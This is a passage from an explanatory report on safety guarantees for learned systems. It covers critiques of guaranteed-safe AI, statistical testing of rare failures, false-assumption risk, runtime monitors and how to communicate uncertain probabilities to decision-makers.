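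Even a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would need a further assumption, because the risks from many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable total. If 1,000 answers each added 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, together they would add 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. Designers could divide the overall limit among the answers, but the paper leaves the rules for this to future work.

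The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. The argument for a small $R$ also doesn't apply to harm that a single ordinary error can cause, as in most warehouse accidents. Because the theorem addresses the danger that a predictor's errors combine to cause harm, even a correct value of $C \cdot R$ would not bound the total probability of harm.

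### Objections to guaranteed safety

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, quotes Andrew Dickson's objection that the approach's proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself". Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could guarantee that its software was free of certain programming errors, but not that the craft would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

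The defence is that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is not wrong. A model that predicts only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a safety proof without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that can happen, and possibly more. The proof has to cover every possibility that the model allows.

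This works well for quantities with known physical limits, but people are much harder to model. In a comment on the same post, one critic asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and checking the specification against all of them. But if the set is broad enough to be sound, it will include people hurting themselves in response to harmless advice, and the verifier will reject the advice. If engineers remove such reactions from the set, the model may no longer be sound. The choice of α in the exploding bandit posed the same problem.

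Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI must predict the world well to carry out complicated dangerous plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This shows at most that such a model could exist, perhaps inside a network that nobody can interpret. They expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in models of human behaviour, and a verifier needs a model that people have reason to trust.

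Another objection is that guarantees will hold only for short periods. Defenders reply that short guarantees can be enough if a simple backup controller can always take over, because the verifier then has to show only that the system will remain recoverable over the next few steps. A warehouse robot's backup can usually apply the brakes, but a backup can't retrieve a confidential file that an agent has already sent to a stranger. The reply therefore covers only actions whose effects somebody can still stop or reverse.

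Proponents also want a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with events and switches to the backup when they differ. Another commenter on the post calls the idea excellent but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real, and describes claims that useful sound overapproximations are feasible as "risible". The claim that monitoring would be pointless seems too strong, because a guarantee that depends on a model is more useful if somebody checks the model. However, a monitor may notice an error only after the harm has happened.

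The proponents' most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Stating the assumptions is worthwhile, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

### Where the programmes stand

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally aimed to show that AI could operate under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. It hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

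In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team for the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

The programme has since moved further from its original aim. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA shifted £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann also writes that the programme will focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

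The new focus suits the method because a program's code determines much of its behaviour, so a model of software can be far more accurate than a model of a warehouse full of people. One project Dalrymple proposed is a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. But a proof that a firewall works does not bound the probability that an AI agent behind it will cause harm.

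LawZero is still pursuing the broader goal. As of July 2026, its Scientist AI paper set out requirements for turning ordinary text into suitable training data but gave no complete algorithm. The future work it lists includes testing the assumptions about language, finding limits on $R$ for specific threats, and making a safety case for agents that use the predictor.

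## Testing small failure probabilities and allowing for false assumptions

Suppose a guardrail for the warehouse robot comes with a certificate that each action causes a collision with probability at most one in a million. The obvious check is to let the robot work and count collisions. If the true failure probability is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. A clean record rules out, at 95% confidence, every $p$ for which this is below 0.05. That leaves

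$$p \;\le\; 1-0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

Testing a claimed collision probability of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a collision, and a single collision raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. The same rule gave the 59 calibration runs for a 95%/95% guarantee, and it requires about three times as many trials as the $1/(n+1)$ limit on conformal prediction.

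At 1,000 actions a day each, one robot would need eight years to complete three million actions and a fleet of 100 would need a month. But the fleet's trials may not be independent. Suppose condensation makes the whole floor slippery on some nights. If the fleet works in one building for 30 nights and all of them are dry, its three million actions include only 30 independent samples of the weather. We can then conclude only that fewer than about one night in ten is slippery.

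### Deaths per mile and failures per flight hour

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this calculation to self-driving cars. In the United States, 1.09 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

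Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a perfect record would fall just short of the standard. More frequent harms are much easier to measure. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its human benchmark, or about 3 instead of 58. Chance could hardly explain a difference that large. However, the miles come from five cities without appreciable snow, so they are little help in predicting how safe the cars would be in a Boston winter.

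Aircraft software must meet a far stricter standard, often a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this requirement as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years. But nobody can test whether software meets it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that fails with probability $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

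Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the fixed system. Retraining a learned model is a much larger change than fixing one line of code.

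Faster computers make it easier to run many tests, and Littlewood and Strigini say in their 2011 review (*Validation of ultra-high dependability…*) that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible. The doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong is correct. Three million simulated runs without a failure are evidence about the real warehouse only if the simulator includes the condensation.

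### Multiplying small numbers

Engineers who cannot test for one in a million can try to calculate it from failure rates that they can test. Butler and Finelli analyse a common design in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together with probability

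$$3 \times (10^{-6})^2 = 3\times10^{-12}.$$

At one input per second, that is about $10^{-8}$ per hour. Without independence, the calculation is invalid, and the failure probability could be as high as about 1% per hour.

Feasible tests cannot confirm that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would then have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicted. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

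Suppose a robot's planner proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 times, and its guardrail misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in a million times. But if 1% of the planner's dangerous proposals involve glass doors, which neither model can detect, the true rate is at least one in 100,000.

### Worst-case priors

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, objects that the calculation for self-driving cars considers only the miles a car has driven. Nobody would put a car on the road without already having reasons to think it safe, and the post recommends asking how much the driving adds to those reasons.

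A Bayesian analysis can answer this, but the answer depends heavily on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no prior knowledge, after $t_0$ hours without failure, gives a further $t$ clean hours the probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To reach a median time to failure of a million hours after that test, an observer using a simple prior from the same family must have started with a median of 999,000 hours, because the test adds only 1,000.

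Few engineers could defend such a prior in full, but they might be able to defend one statement about it, such as "we are 99% confident that $p$ is at most one in a million". Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the statements that the assessor can justify and gives the least favourable result over all priors consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a formula for the lowest probability that the next $m$ runs are failure-free after $k$ failure-free runs.

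In the example with $m=1$, the worst prior puts 99% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly one in a million and the other 1% on a rate of about $1/k$. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure in the tests, and a much lower one would add little to the chance of failure on the next run. The table compares the result with a uniform prior, which treats all values of $p$ as equally likely.

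| Clean trials | Failure probability on the next run, worst case given 99% confidence | Same, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 100 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 102 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 210,000 | 1 in 1,002 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 10,002 |

Ten thousand trials now give almost as much assurance as three million did before, because they only have to expose serious defects. The 99% has to come from other evidence, such as a proof, a design review or experience with similar robots.

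Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. Suppose the engineers want more confidence that $p$ is at most one in a million, the kind of claim considered in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). The worst prior then puts the remaining 1% just above one in a million, where tests can't distinguish it from the rest, so the worst-case confidence stays at 99% however many clean trials they run. The method also needs a model of how the trials depend on each other, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

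### The risk that the assumptions are false

A certificate of one in a million gives the failure probability if its assumptions hold. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about scientific risk assessments in general: a calculated probability of disaster is conditional on the argument being sound. Applied to a certificate, their formula is

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{fail}] = \mathbb{P}[\text{fail}\mid \text{hold}]\;\mathbb{P}[\text{hold}] + \mathbb{P}[\text{fail}\mid \text{false}]\;\mathbb{P}[\text{false}],$$

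where "hold" means that all the assumptions are true and "false" that at least one is not. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an assumption is false, and that the robot then has a collision on 10% of its actions. The total is

$$0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.001,$$

or one in 1,000. The certificate's own number contributes about a thousandth of this risk. The table shows what happens when the engineers improve one input at a time.

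| Improvement | Total risk per action |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Certified probability cut from one in a million to one in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a false assumption cut from 1% to 0.1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| Failure rate under a false assumption cut from 10% to 1% | 1 in 9,900 |

A better proof is worth having only if the certified probability is about as large as the product of the other two inputs, here 0.1%, or larger. If the certified probability is 5%, the same doubts raise the total only to 5.05%. If it is below 0.1%, the engineers would do better to check the floor-grip assumption or fit a soft bumper, which works whether or not the model is right.

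The 10% is not especially pessimistic. In the supply-chain study described earlier, sets that were supposed to miss 10% of outcomes missed 86% on one task after conditions changed.

The total risk is one in 1,000 per action, but the chance of a collision in 1,000 actions is about 1.1%, well below the 63% calculated earlier for independent failures, because a false assumption is usually false all day. If the assumptions hold, the chance is about 0.1%, and if they don't, a collision is practically certain. Because a false assumption usually persists, a short trial can help detect it. If it would cause collisions on 10% of actions, 44 actions without a collision cut the chance that an assumption is false from 1% to about 0.01%. The trial only helps with assumptions that are already false while it runs, so it gives no protection against brakes that wear out later.

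Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Their example of a model failure is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one isotope, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. They also examine an argument that a particle collider had less than a two in a billion chance per year of creating a dangerous form of matter that would destroy the Earth. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. Other researchers found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years.

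When the calculated risk is one in a billion, uncertainty about the argument behind it will probably raise the estimate, because practically any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for moderate probabilities, this uncertainty could just as well lower it.

### Where the 1% comes from

The chance that an assumption is false is a guess, so the failure rate calculated from it is also a guess. Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected practitioners reject probabilities for design faults altogether, as a "dangerous temptation for self-delusion". A made-up 1% could give a false impression of rigour, but leaving out the chance of a false assumption amounts to setting it to zero, which is the most optimistic guess.

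Ranges are often enough to make a decision. Suppose the engineers can say only that the chance of a false assumption is between 0.1% and 10%, and that the failure rate would then be between 1% and 50%. The total risk is between one in 91,000 and one in 20. Even the low end is at least ten times worse than one in a million. If the company needs one in 10,000, the range is too wide to show whether the system meets that requirement, but the engineers know which two inputs to investigate.

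They can also work backwards. If a system fails 10% of the time when an assumption is false, the chance of a false assumption must be at most one in 100,000 for such failures to add no more than one in a million to the total. Someone would then have to argue that, among certificates that look equally good, at most one in 100,000 rests on a false assumption. Ord and colleagues apply this method to the Large Hadron Collider. If society accepted 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They could find no argument for a value that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of a safety analysis of the collider, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. A calculated probability that small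 has no practical effect on the total.

Experts can supply the inputs when there are no data. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgements, and have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, also expect expert judgement to remain necessary, because much of the uncertainty is epistemic. If an expert is 99% confident in a certificate and can say nothing about the other 1%, that is enough to calculate a worst case. With no test data, the worst case is the 1 in 100 in the first row of the earlier table.

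Track records would be better than opinions for estimating how often certificates are flawed. Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough guide to how often published arguments fail, and cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws because many flawed papers are never retracted. Unlike a paper, a certificate for a learned controller also has to stay valid through wear, new floors and software updates, so 1% seems more likely to be too low than too high for certificates.

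A company could keep its own record of how often its certificates' assumptions turned out to be false. It would need a long one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability of success next time is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

If the assumptions behind 20 past certificates had all held, there would still be a 4.5% chance that the next certificate's assumptions do not all hold. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 98 such certificates. The past cases also have to resemble the new one, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between software projects. Even so, such a record would be more informative than anything most companies now have. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

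Ord and colleagues recommend making a second argument for safety, which can reduce the chance that the whole case rests on a mistake. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. As with program versions, though, the flaws may not be independent. Two certificates can both be wrong because they use the same simulator, or because the teams that produced them both forgot condensation.

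### Monitoring the assumptions

Engineers can also check the assumptions while the system runs. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose a separate monitor for each assumption behind a safety proof. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption currently holds. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow a pipeline and avoid obstacles, with a proof that rests on six assumptions:

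- the vehicle started in a state that the proof covers;
- it responds to commands as the model predicts;
- the error in the measured distance to an obstacle is within a limit;
- the errors in the measured distance and heading to the pipeline are within limits;
- the detector misses no obstacles;
- the detector reports no obstacles that aren't there.

If all six assumptions hold, the vehicle is safe. If one fails, it may still be safe, so the probability that all six hold is a lower bound on the probability of safety. To tighten the bound, Ruchkin and colleagues ignore assumptions that don't matter at the moment. For example, when the detector reports no obstacle, missed obstacles matter but false reports and distance errors don't. The paper's formula swaps the assumptions about missed and false obstacles, contradicting the explanation just above it. The error is easy to correct, but a monitor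 programmed from the formula as printed would ignore missed obstacles when the detector reports no obstacle.

The monitors' outputs then have to be combined, but the assumptions may not be independent, since murky water can violate several at once. When every assumption must hold, this dependence makes little difference if each is very probable. With five assumptions at 99% each, the probability that all hold is at least 95% however they depend on each other, and 95.1% if they are independent. Dependence matters much more when only one of two assumptions has to hold, for example because the vehicle can navigate with either of its two sonars. At 95% each, the probability that at least one holds is 99.75% if they are independent, but 95% if murky water always makes both fail together.

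The paper sets out a plan and reports no measured performance, but a calculation with assumed error rates shows what a monitor could achieve. Suppose the warehouse robot's assumptions are false on 1% of shifts. A monitor raises the alarm on 90% of those shifts and on 5% of the others, and the robot stops when it does. If the monitor stays quiet, the chance of a false assumption is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.1}{0.01\times0.1+0.99\times0.95} \approx 0.11\%.$$

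The risk per action falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,300. No tightening of the certified probability could have reduced it this much. However, 85% of the alarms are false. Staff who get used to restarting the robot after false alarms may restart it after a real one, which would undo much of the benefit. Statistical shift detectors can make this worse, since those in the supply-chain study also raised the alarm when coverage hardly changed.

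The 90% detection rate is also an estimate, probably from violations the engineers thought of and staged. If half of real violations are of kinds the monitor cannot detect, its detection rate is 45% and the risk is about one in 1,700. Such blind spots are likely because a monitor often depends on the sensors it is supposed to check. The underwater vehicle never observes its true distance from an obstacle, only the sonar reading. If a monitor's stated confidence is too high in murky water, the combined figure is no longer a lower bound on safety.

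Ruchkin and colleagues also note that the confidence concerns assumptions only up to the present moment, so a robot can have good reason to be confident just before it reaches a puddle that violates them. Some assumptions also produce no evidence that a monitor could use. Engineers can track brake wear by comparing predicted and actual stopping distances, but they cannot observe whether a function's norm is below 10 between the tested settings, or whether the true theory is among a guardrail's hypotheses. Monitoring therefore cannot update the engineers' judgement, made before the robot started work, of how likely such assumptions are to be false.

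## Reporting a guarantee to the people who must decide

Engineers' doubts about an untestable assumption are useful only if they reach the person who decides. Suppose the warehouse manager must decide whether the robot may work in a busy aisle, and she receives a summary that reads "safe with 99% probability". If that means a 1% chance of a collision on each of 1,000 actions a day, she should expect about 3,650 collisions a year, costing €7.3 million at €2,000 each. If it means a 1% chance of one collision in a year, the expected cost is €20 a year.

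In this example, "safe with 99% probability" means neither. It is somebody's shortened version of a two-level guarantee. The engineers made 299 test stops on dry floors in spring and set the braking margin at the largest error. By the rule for two-level guarantees, they can be 95% confident that at most 1 in 100 later stops will overrun the margin and touch the obstacle, if conditions stay the same.

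### What the short version leaves out

The manager needs to know that the certificate covers contact with an obstacle and that the probability is per stop. With 50 stops a day, it allows an average of one contact every two days. She may accept that if the obstacles are cardboard boxes, but not if they are people.

She also needs to know that the 1 in 100 is a share of stops, while the 95% is about whether the test stops gave a large enough margin. If they didn't, every robot with that margin will touch obstacles too often, so she might start with one robot.

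A report of a guarantee should include the evidence for its assumptions. The assumption that floor grip stays constant is better supported if the engineers measured grip on 300 shifts than if they copied a figure from a data sheet. It also helps to say what happens if an assumption fails, because worn brakes that add 3 cm to each stop call for a different response from brakes that lock.

The conditions of use matter most, because the manager can often control them. She can't change a kernel or a failure allowance, but she can park the robot when the floor is wet if someone tells her it was tested on dry floors. She shouldn't count on an alarm instead, because Rudner and Toner warn that it is often impossible to detect when the assumptions of conformal prediction have failed.

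### Keeping the calculation apart from doubts about it

Climate scientists, food safety assessors and nuclear regulators also have to report probabilities that depend on imperfect models. Their guidance differs mainly on whether to adjust the probability to reflect doubts about the model, report those doubts alongside it, or do further analysis.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its authors to state their confidence beside a probability unless that confidence is high or very high. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes likelihood, which is a probability, from confidence, which is a judgement on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence depends on the evidence and on how far it agrees, and readers should not interpret it as a probability. When one finding depends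 on another, authors should evaluate and report the certainty of each separately.

Under these rules, the engineers would have to report that at least 99 in 100 stops are safe if floors and brakes stay as they were in the tests, and then state how confident they are that those conditions will hold. One spring of testing is limited evidence about a whole year, so "medium" confidence would be more than the evidence supports.

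This format makes the condition hard to overlook, but the manager can't calculate with "medium confidence". The IPCC's verbal scale for likelihood is too coarse for safety work. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. For a robot that performs 1,000 actions a day, a failure probability of 1% means ten failures a day, while one in a billion means one failure in about 2,700 years. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves prefer numerical ranges or full distributions where there is enough information.

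*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), asks assessors to consider whatever a model leaves out, including doubts about its assumptions, when they judge the overall uncertainty. The experts then state how certain they are as a percentage, which should reflect those doubts. To avoid confusion with the frequency of the event itself, the guidance recommends sentences such as "90% certain that at most 3 in 10,000 sheep would be affected".

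That form suits a two-level guarantee well. Suppose the engineers see a 10% chance that working stops differ in some important way from their test stops, even on dry floors. If nothing in the test records looks unusual, their certainty that at most 1 in 100 stops ends in contact is at least

$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855.$$

Hart and colleagues advise against unjustified precision and usually allow one or two significant figures, so the engineers would report "at least 85% certain". If the engineers couldn't put any number on their doubts, they would have to say so. If the probability could be anywhere between 0 and 100%, the assessment counts as inconclusive, however small a chance of failure the proof allows.

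EFSA's assessors can call a routine product "safe" without qualification if the assessment follows a standard procedure and involves only the usual uncertainties, which the procedure's built-in safety factors cover. A robot maker could do the same if it agreed with its regulator on fixed allowances for wear, wet floors and retraining. Until they agree, its engineers have to argue each case separately.

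### Doubts that call for different work

A manager can't learn from a single certainty figure what to do about the missing 15%. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) is more useful here, because it divides epistemic uncertainty into three types and gives a treatment for each. It covers probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), which calculate the frequency of nuclear accidents from the failure rates of parts and people.

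Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in an accepted model, such as a sensor's failure rate. Analysts describe it with a probability distribution, calculate how it affects the result, and often compare the result's mean with an official limit. They sometimes make the mistake of treating several numbers as independent when they come from the same data.

For example, suppose a robot has two identical sensors and hits something only if both fail. The engineers give a 90% chance that this type of sensor fails once in 1,000 uses, and a 10% chance that it fails once in 10. The average failure probability is 1.09%, and squaring it suggests that both fail once in about 8,400 uses. But if the type is bad, both sensors are bad. Even if their failures are otherwise independent, the correct average is

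$$0.9 \times 0.001^2 + 0.1 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.001,$$

or once in 1,000 uses. The same mistake is easy to make with a fleet of robots that share one learned model.

Model uncertainty arises when experts can't agree which model is right. Analysts usually deal with it by making an assumption and testing how much the result changes under another. Drouin and colleagues want the plant's operator and the regulator to understand what each assumption is, which part of the analysis it affects, how it changes the result, and whether it errs on the safe side. For a Gaussian process certificate, engineers would recompute the band with other kernels and norms. For a Bayesian network, they would try other priors and other approximations to the posterior. If the robot counts as safe under one kernel but not under another that fits the data equally well, the engineers should report both results to the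 manager.

Completeness uncertainty covers risks that are missing from the model. When analysts know of an omission, they can extend the model or show with a pessimistic calculation that the missing risk is small. For omissions nobody has thought of, Drouin and colleagues rely on safety margins, monitoring and corrective action. The soft bumper from the previous section is one such remedy.

Engineers preparing a certificate should find the nuclear scheme the most useful of the three, because it shows what to do next. EFSA's sentence is better for the manager, who wants to know how much to believe. Both require somebody to supply the 10%. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend that each expert write down an estimate before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They also warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes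 from an incomplete understanding of the system.

### One number or a range

A manager has good reasons to want a single number. She may have to compare the robot with a company limit of one collision in 10,000 actions, or with a competitor's robot. And for a single action, the range around the number doesn't matter. If the collision probability is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the chance of a collision on the next action is 1%, the same as if the probability were known to be 1%.

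The range does matter when she can learn something before committing. One robot might collide on exactly 1 in 1,000 actions. Another might have a 99% chance of being perfect and a 1% chance of colliding on 1 action in 10. Both have an average risk of 1 in 1,000, so a report that gives only the average would not distinguish them. But from a short trial like the one in the previous section, she would learn almost nothing about the first robot and be nearly certain whether the second is defective.

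Hart and colleagues note that people tend to prefer a 30% chance of a gain to a chance of between 20% and 40%. A supplier who honestly reports a range could therefore lose business to one who reports only the midpoint. A buyer can prevent this by requiring the same information from both.

Many experts also fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 participants read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

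The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by 0.17, which was not statistically significant. Across all four experiments, the average reductions were 0.55 for sentences and 0.15 for ranges, and both were significant. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number. When the topic was migration, people's reactions to uncertainty didn't depend on their prior attitudes.

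The researchers then ran a field experiment on the BBC News website, in which 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Some versions gave a range of 3.7% to 4.1% alongside the reported rate of 3.9%. Readers of those versions considered the figure slightly more uncertain, but trusted it and its producers about as much as other readers did. Adding only the word "estimated" did not significantly change how uncertain readers considered the figure.

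A later paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, again found that admitting uncertainty without a number lowered trust in the information more than giving a range did. But people react to ranges differently. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

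So engineers have little reason to hide a range for fear of losing trust. But when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, or changed the wording to match, readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was didn't change significantly. A manager might also react the same way to "between 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 900" and "between 1 in 91,000 and 1 in 20". The report should therefore explain what each end of the range would mean for her, for example one collision every three months or 50 a day.

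These experiments measured trust among people who had no decision to make. In a safety report, more trust isn't always better. If a certificate doesn't account for wet floors, the report should lower the manager's trust in it.

### Numbers that outlive their conditions

Precise figures can also make an estimate seem more reliable than it is. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* warns that quantification can exaggerate accuracy, but adds that different people understand verbal terms differently. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, discusses employees of AI companies who say there is a 20% chance of AI killing everyone. Many of their colleagues would take this as a personal opinion, but the public mostly sees probabilities in rain forecasts, polls and surgery odds, and so assumes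 that an expert's number comes from a well-understood procedure. Similarly, a client would be angry to learn that a financial adviser had guessed a "0.05% chance of going bust".

A safety certificate for a learned model mixes calculated numbers with judgements. In the braking example, anybody can repeat the calculation behind the 95%, but the 10% chance that the tests were unrepresentative is an opinion. Multiplying 95% by the remaining 90% gives about 85%, which looks as if it came from the same procedure as the 95%. The report should label the 85% as a judgement and show both inputs.

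Valentine suggests explaining the whole situation first and then giving the number one would choose if forced to, but notes that people usually quote the number without the explanation. That is how the braking certificate became "safe with 99% probability". Engineers can make the condition harder to drop by putting it in the same clause as the number. "On dry floors, at most 1 stop in 100" is short enough to quote whole, whereas a condition that appears only on page 12 will be left out.

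Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest reporting both. Hart and colleagues recommend that summaries for the general public state certainty about the more likely outcome. In a safety report it seems better to give both probabilities, because "99 in 100 stops are safe" draws attention away from the unsafe stop that the manager has to plan for.

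### People who decide with prediction sets

People receive some guarantees one decision at a time. For example, a remote operator may see the set of labels that conformal prediction can't rule out for an object in the robot's path. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the best way to use such a set is not well defined, because the set doesn't show which labels are more likely. They describe several strategies people might follow.

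Suppose the set contains "pallet" and "person", with 95% coverage, and the operator knows that 20% of objects in the aisle are pallets and 1% are people. One strategy spreads the 95% over the set in proportion to these frequencies, which gives "person" a probability of

$$0.95 \times \frac{0.01}{0.01+0.20} \approx 4.5\%.$$

Another divides the probability equally and gives 50%. A third prepares for the worst label in the set and stops the robot. Three operators could act differently on the same guarantee, and they can't determine from the 95% who is right. The first strategy applies an average coverage rate to a single image, a mistake that Hullman and colleagues also find in applied papers that describe conformal prediction as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. The second ignores the possibility that the correct label is missing from the set.

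Even the cautious strategy can fail if it ignores labels outside the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) studies decisions that minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution consistent with the coverage guarantee. Suppose an unnecessary halt costs €10 and hitting a person costs €1 million. If "person" is not in the set, the guarantee still allows a 5% chance that a person is there, so driving on could have an expected cost of €50,000. This criterion would justify driving on only if the allowed failure rate were below 1 in 100,000. An operator's instructions should state the action for each kind of set, and the engineers should derive that action from the costs.

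In experiments, prediction sets help people, within limits. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in an online comment, and classify a name in a sentence. Participants received either no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set.

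People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed three labels on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. But the model's own first choice was right 67.2% of the time on that task, and it also beat the assisted humans at classifying names. For some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people who had its help tended to do worse than people who didn't.

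Participants chose an answer from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time when the stated coverage was 94%, 92% and 98%, respectively, so they seem to have relied on the sets about as much as they should. But they saw the correct answer after every trial, which may have taught them how far to trust the sets. A manager who sees one serious accident in ten years can't learn this way and has to rely on the stated number.

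*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) used a harder task with 1,000 possible labels. Its 599 participants each labelled 16 images, some artificially blurred or covered with snow or frost. The table shows their accuracy, as estimated by the study's statistical model.

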